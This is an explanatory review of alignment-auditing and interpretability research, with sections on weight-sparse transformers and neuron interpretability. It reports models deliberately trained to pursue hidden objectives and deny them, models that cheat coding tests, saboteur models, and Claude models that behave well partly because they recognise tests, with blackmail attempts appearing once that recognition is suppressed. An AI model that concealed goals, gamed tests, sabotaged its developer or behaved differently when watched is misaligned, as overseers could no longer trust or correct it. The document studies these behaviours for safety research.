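Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. The model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To succeed, auditors had to discover the single motive behind these habits, which was to please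 reward models.

Four teams tried to find the planted objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that some could only question the model, while others could also examine its internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It could be found in several ways, including looking for relevant features in the activations, searching the training data for the invented documents, and questioning the model.

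An audit is a harder test than an appealing example. The published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation came from the quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight. In an audit, researchers know the right answer before the auditors start, so a convincing but false explanation counts as a failure. Researchers can also give a tool to only some auditors and compare how often each group succeeds.

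Four teams are too few for that comparison, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. Teams could also find the answer in several ways, so a team's success doesn't show that it needed internal features. The flaw was artificial, and the special documents used to create it may have left clearer traces than ordinary training would.

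### Replaying the audit with AI agents

An AI agent can repeat an audit from scratch, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use internal tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

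Internal tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, an internal tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a check confirmed this. But the researchers had also used this audit to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on a new model.

Anthropic later explained that the internal tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data. Tracing behaviour this way may not help with a real flaw, because the examples that caused it could be extremely rare or might not exist as a distinct group. The company therefore tested natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, without giving the auditing agents any training data. Agents with these descriptions found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without them, even when those agents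 had other internal tools.

That is a clear improvement, but at least 85 per cent of the audits with descriptions still failed. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed, such as adding chocolate, to reward models, and didn't reveal many more odd habits. Anthropic calls the audit a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

Researchers also tried the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model likely to say. On the model with the hidden objective, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the objective, and the older logit lens found neither word in the model that had it. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. A team that didn't might have missed them among ordinary words such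 as "chat" and "assistant", which made up most of the list.

A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which almost never appeared for a normal model. These words became more common as the model cheated during training, but many already appeared when it had only been trained on documents about cheating. The lens may therefore partly detect what was in a model's training documents, whether or not the model acts on it.

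### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger version of that training.

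The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because the auditor of a real model wouldn't know which guess to believe. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool, so each success rate in this table covers 896 runs.

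| Extra tool | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Batch of plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Batch of user messages written by the model | 53.2 |
| Batch of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use activations. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent reads the results. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, its success rate stayed at about 35 per cent.

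Honesty steering is one of five internal tools in the test. The others are a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model under audit:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change from adding an internal tool (percentage points) |
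|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Across all four groups, the gains and losses almost cancel out. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little in any group.

An internal tool could still make a large difference for a particular behaviour. One model had learned from documents to criticise laws that regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also discovered this in 15 runs with the batch of plain texts.

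Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent or a human expert might have used the same tools better.

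The comparison may underrate some internal tools. The agent received sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle readings only for 50 fixed prompts, so it couldn't use those tools to examine a suspicious reply. The sparse autoencoder was also made for the original Llama model and may have lacked features for the planted behaviours. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may make the planted behaviours easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely.

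### From planted flaws to ordinary behaviour

Internal tools add less when a model's own text reveals the answer. *Pando* (2026) compared tools on models whose explanations of themselves were faithful, missing or misleading. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal tool. Some internal tools helped when the explanations were missing or misleading.

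*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. Agents found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When they had no tools for inspecting a model's internals, their success correlated closely (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. An audit's result can depend heavily on which flaw the researchers plant.

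Audits also need to avoid false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

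Tools that find planted flaws may not explain ordinary behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles had all helped in earlier audits, but none improved predictions when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on behaviour that nobody had planted. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools.

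Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports on its new models. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards tend to examine more sophisticated behaviour, which may be easier to recognise in activations. But they question how much a typical finding proves. For example, a tool might indicate that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise, and a description of its activations is limited evidence of that. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive, and separating what the tool revealed from what anyone could have learned by reading the conversation.

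Changing the activations can provide stronger evidence. In a simulation where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens listed words including "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason Claude had behaved well, though it still refused in most runs after the change.

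### A simple probe beats a sparse autoencoder

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting users' harmful intent from the activations of a Gemma 2 model. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which disguised a harmful request or made a harmless one look harmful.

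They had expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns than a probe that uses every activation. The results contradicted this:

| Classifier | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | Poor | Much worse than the linear probe |
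| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may have succeeded by combining many others.

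The features did help the researchers clean their data by showing that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe by leaving it fewer misleading clues.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data with planted features instead of a planted flaw. Three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other projects had also found them disappointing for practical tasks.

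This is consistent with the audits in which internal tools helped, because training a linear probe requires labelled examples, and somebody must already know what to look for to collect them. Researchers can collect examples of harmful requests, but the teams auditing the chocolate-loving model had no examples of its objective. Smith and colleagues still expect sparse autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour.

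### Practical tasks or full understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) bases a general policy on this experience. The team had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. It now tries the simplest method first and judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks related to a larger goal. It gives the audit by Marks and colleagues as an example of a good proxy task, because finding a hidden goal requires understanding the model.

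The team also describes a success with a simple method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not provide a better direction.

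According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. The DeepMind team, however, can't rule out that reverse-engineering a whole network would work with more time. It considers this one bet among several, but wants to judge the work by practical results too.

A commenter on the forum version of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that people can almost never foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who pursue both understanding and a measurable result will end up putting the measurement first. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because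 nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. The practical part of this criticism is too harsh, since the descriptions did raise the success rate in Anthropic's audit.

The warning about measurement has more support. Researchers can measure success only on flaws they thought to plant, and a tool that finds those flaws may miss others. DeepMind acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. A complete account of a network wouldn't have this weakness, but no method comes close to providing one for a large model.

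The two sides are closer on how to test an idea. DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, including one about what an intervention will do. Newton's theory passed tests of that kind long before anyone knew all its uses. The two sides still disagree about whether research should have to prove useful within about ten years, as the DeepMind team wants.

### Who can look inside

All the internal tools in these audits use a model's activations, so the auditor must have the weights or work with someone who does. Claude's weights aren't public, so only Anthropic and people it gives access can audit Claude this way. Tracing a flaw to its source may also require the training data, which companies rarely publish.

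Access alone doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed. Anthropic says that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs carefully. Its English descriptions of activations are easier to read, but before trusting them, its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm these with other methods. In AuditBench, agents often had the right evidence but still missed the behaviour.

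Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can't do any of this. She can notice the chocolate, but she needs a specialist with access to the model to find out why it is there.

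## Training transformers with few connections

Auditors have to work with whatever network training has produced. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that the finished networks would be easier to trace.

A weight connects two numbers in a network, and a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer whose vectors hold 2,048 numbers, a neuron has 4,096 connections, half for reading and half for writing. According to the superposition hypothesis, dense networks mix unrelated features in the same neuron. A neuron with only a few connections has less room to do this.

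### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models learned to predict the next token of Python code from 35 billion tokens generated by other OpenAI models. After each training step, a program kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights (0.9, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). A zero weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough.

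The program starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The program also sets about three-quarters of the activations to zero at several points in each layer.

A table of how strongly each token predicts the next is the one part of the model that stays dense, so the few remaining weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens. A reader can understand this table without tracing anything.

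### Isolating the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can do it. The circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, or a single number that an attention head or feed-forward block reads, computes or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

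Each node i has a switch that depends on an adjustable number τᵢ:

switch = 1 if τᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

When the switch is 0, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. The program adjusts the switches to minimise

task error + c · number of nodes switched on

where c is the price of a node. A tiny change in τᵢ usually leaves the switch where it was, so the program has no slope to follow. It uses the slope of a smooth curve as a substitute. The usual target is a task error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

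The researchers then tested whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the task. When they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average, the model could still do the task. When they fixed only the circuit's nodes, it did much worse. The second result is more informative, because the pruning program searches specifically for nodes that pass the sufficiency test.

### Closing a Python string

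A string in Python can start with a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark has to match. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Take the unfinished line `print('hello`, in which the model treats `('` as one token:

1. The first feed-forward block reads the vector for `('`. One of its neurons becomes positive for either kind of opening mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark.
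2. Another neuron in the same block becomes positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records which kind of mark it is.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the last position.
4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

An attention head finds a position by multiplying a number at the current position, the query q, by a number at each earlier position, the key k. The share of attention that position j receives is

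share = e^(q·kⱼ) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ)

Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then receives 148.4/157.4, or 94 per cent, of the attention. If the signal is −2 for a single mark and +2 for a double mark, the head delivers about −1.9 or +1.9 to the last position. These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found the same steps.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance. But some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training text.

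### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Anyone who understands this method can see how to fool it. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake the long nested list for a simple one.

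The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results test the explanation better than the circuit's size does, because the predictions concerned new inputs and could have been wrong.

This circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six channels have 283 connections, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers also rescaled two nodes by hand to remove steps that seemed redundant. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partly readable. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

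### What sparsity costs

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of sparsity and size separately:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |

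A larger model has more possible connections to select from during training, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them. But the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because AI chips work fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. On an H100 chip, the units for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think better programs could reduce this overhead, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Guide Labs saw no sign of a growing penalty for the concept module in Steerling-8B, but that module leaves the transformer's layers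 opaque.

The team wants to study mechanisms rather than sell readable models. One of the researchers writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside, but that they accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and learn which patterns to look for in larger dense models.

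### Bridges to a dense model

That plan works only if dense models use similar circuits. To investigate, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder f, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which converts them back. Part of the training minimises

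Σ [ error(f(h_dense), h_sparse) + error(g(h_sparse), h_dense) ]

where h_dense and h_sparse are the two models' activations at the same layer. The training also runs hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other, and pushes their predictions towards those of the dense model. This encourages the sparse model to match the dense one's computation as well as its activations.

A researcher can then change one readable number in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's number for the type of quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a number related to lines that should end in a colon, such as `while True`. The dense model became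 more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

The evidence so far consists of these two hand-picked changes in one four-layer dense model. They show that the bridge can find a direction that affects the output, but not that the dense model computes that direction with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting largely the same tokens, but two models can make similar errors for different reasons.

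"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does, but somebody would have to choose in advance which text might reveal the problem.

### When pruning finds a circuit that wasn't there

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks. On a third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did.

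Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. The model had to continue the opening of a sentence about a man with "is", and one about a woman with "when". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". It is slightly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but there was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule.

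One possible cause is that a large network contains many nodes with opposing effects. A commenter on Drori's post points out that a program can produce almost any answer by choosing which nodes to delete, and recommends testing a circuit while deleting subsets of the other nodes, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard analysis of a brain scan suggested that a dead salmon was responding to pictures of people.

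Drori also found that pruning could change a node's role. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. So a correct description of the pruned circuit could be wrong about the full model.

In another test, the model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with "him" or "her". During pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match Rita's gender. Drori ran the program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it can't have relied on that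 shortcut.

These results cast doubt on the 16-fold figure, because a circuit's size doesn't show whether it is faithful. They cast less doubt on the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. Drori also fixed deleted nodes at zero instead of their average, and says that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning, leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile, and recommends comparing sparse and dense models again with a better pruning method.

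### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) avoided pruning in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across ordinary text, not just in one task.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model mattered mainly at the words "import" and "from". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't:

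recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored where the rule applies − original error) / D

inverse = 1 − (error with the weight restored everywhere else − original error) / D

where D is the increase in error from deleting the weight completely. Suppose deletion adds 100 units of error. Restoring the weight where the rule applies leaves 10 of them, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves 85, so the inverse is 0.15. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.85. A rule needed at least 0.75 to pass, and it could apply to no more than half of all positions.

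The researchers tested each weight's best rule on new text, first on one sample and then on ten. The stricter test required a reliably high average over the ten samples. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | One new sample (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0 | 1.5 |
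| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract reports 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which matches neither test. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, in line with the single sample. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the stricter test, the sparse model's share of readable weights was about six times the dense model's.

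Even so, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed that test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zero weights, which do nothing, when they write that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation. Using a different language model to write the rules also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

Some failures may come from the form of the rules. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when the rule could also use the previous eight tokens. The rules can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". A successful rule identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes, so a list of such rules does not yet describe a circuit.

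### A neuron for cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks are already readable, although he had helped collect the early evidence that they weren't. If he is right, there is less reason to train sparse networks.

The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign that networks store unrelated things together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

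He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he considers 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons there easy to interpret in the new version, which has the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had a neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect small networks to combine unrelated things instead.

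In this example, too, design made a network more readable. But the changes were ordinary improvements, without the drawbacks of removing 999 of every 1,000 weights.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90 per cent of the halves had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. In an Anthropic study the same year, the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

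The models, tools and standards have changed since then, so the figures can't show how much clearer the networks themselves are. Cammarata says the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who hadn't watched it develop might miss the connection and call the finished neuron a mixture.

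### Testing ordinary neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire. They deleted the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. So people may need to explain only a neuron's strong activations.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of what neurons do. Another model used a neuron's description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is often unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the deleted neuron with the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this method could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues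 acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated roles.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the same word, "John", in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

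*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind found a similar result with sparse autoencoder features. Using neurons doesn't require training a second network, and the paper also reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

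### Readable neurons and unread connections

*Media Monitor* also reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

Potts's description fits the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, better than it fits the experiments that followed in November. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90 per cent, because the two measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how millions of them combine to produce medical advice or a lie. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

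The tests may also use the wrong text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A description of a neuron can work well on ordinary text but fail on the unusual prompt that matters. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

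The new work on neurons weakens one reason for sparse training, that dense models lack readable units. Another reason, that sparse models have few enough connections to trace, still largely holds. A person can follow all nine connections that the sparse model uses to close a string, whereas even a clearly labeled neuron in a dense model may have thousands. On Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's stricter test, hardly any single weight in a dense model had a rule that worked.
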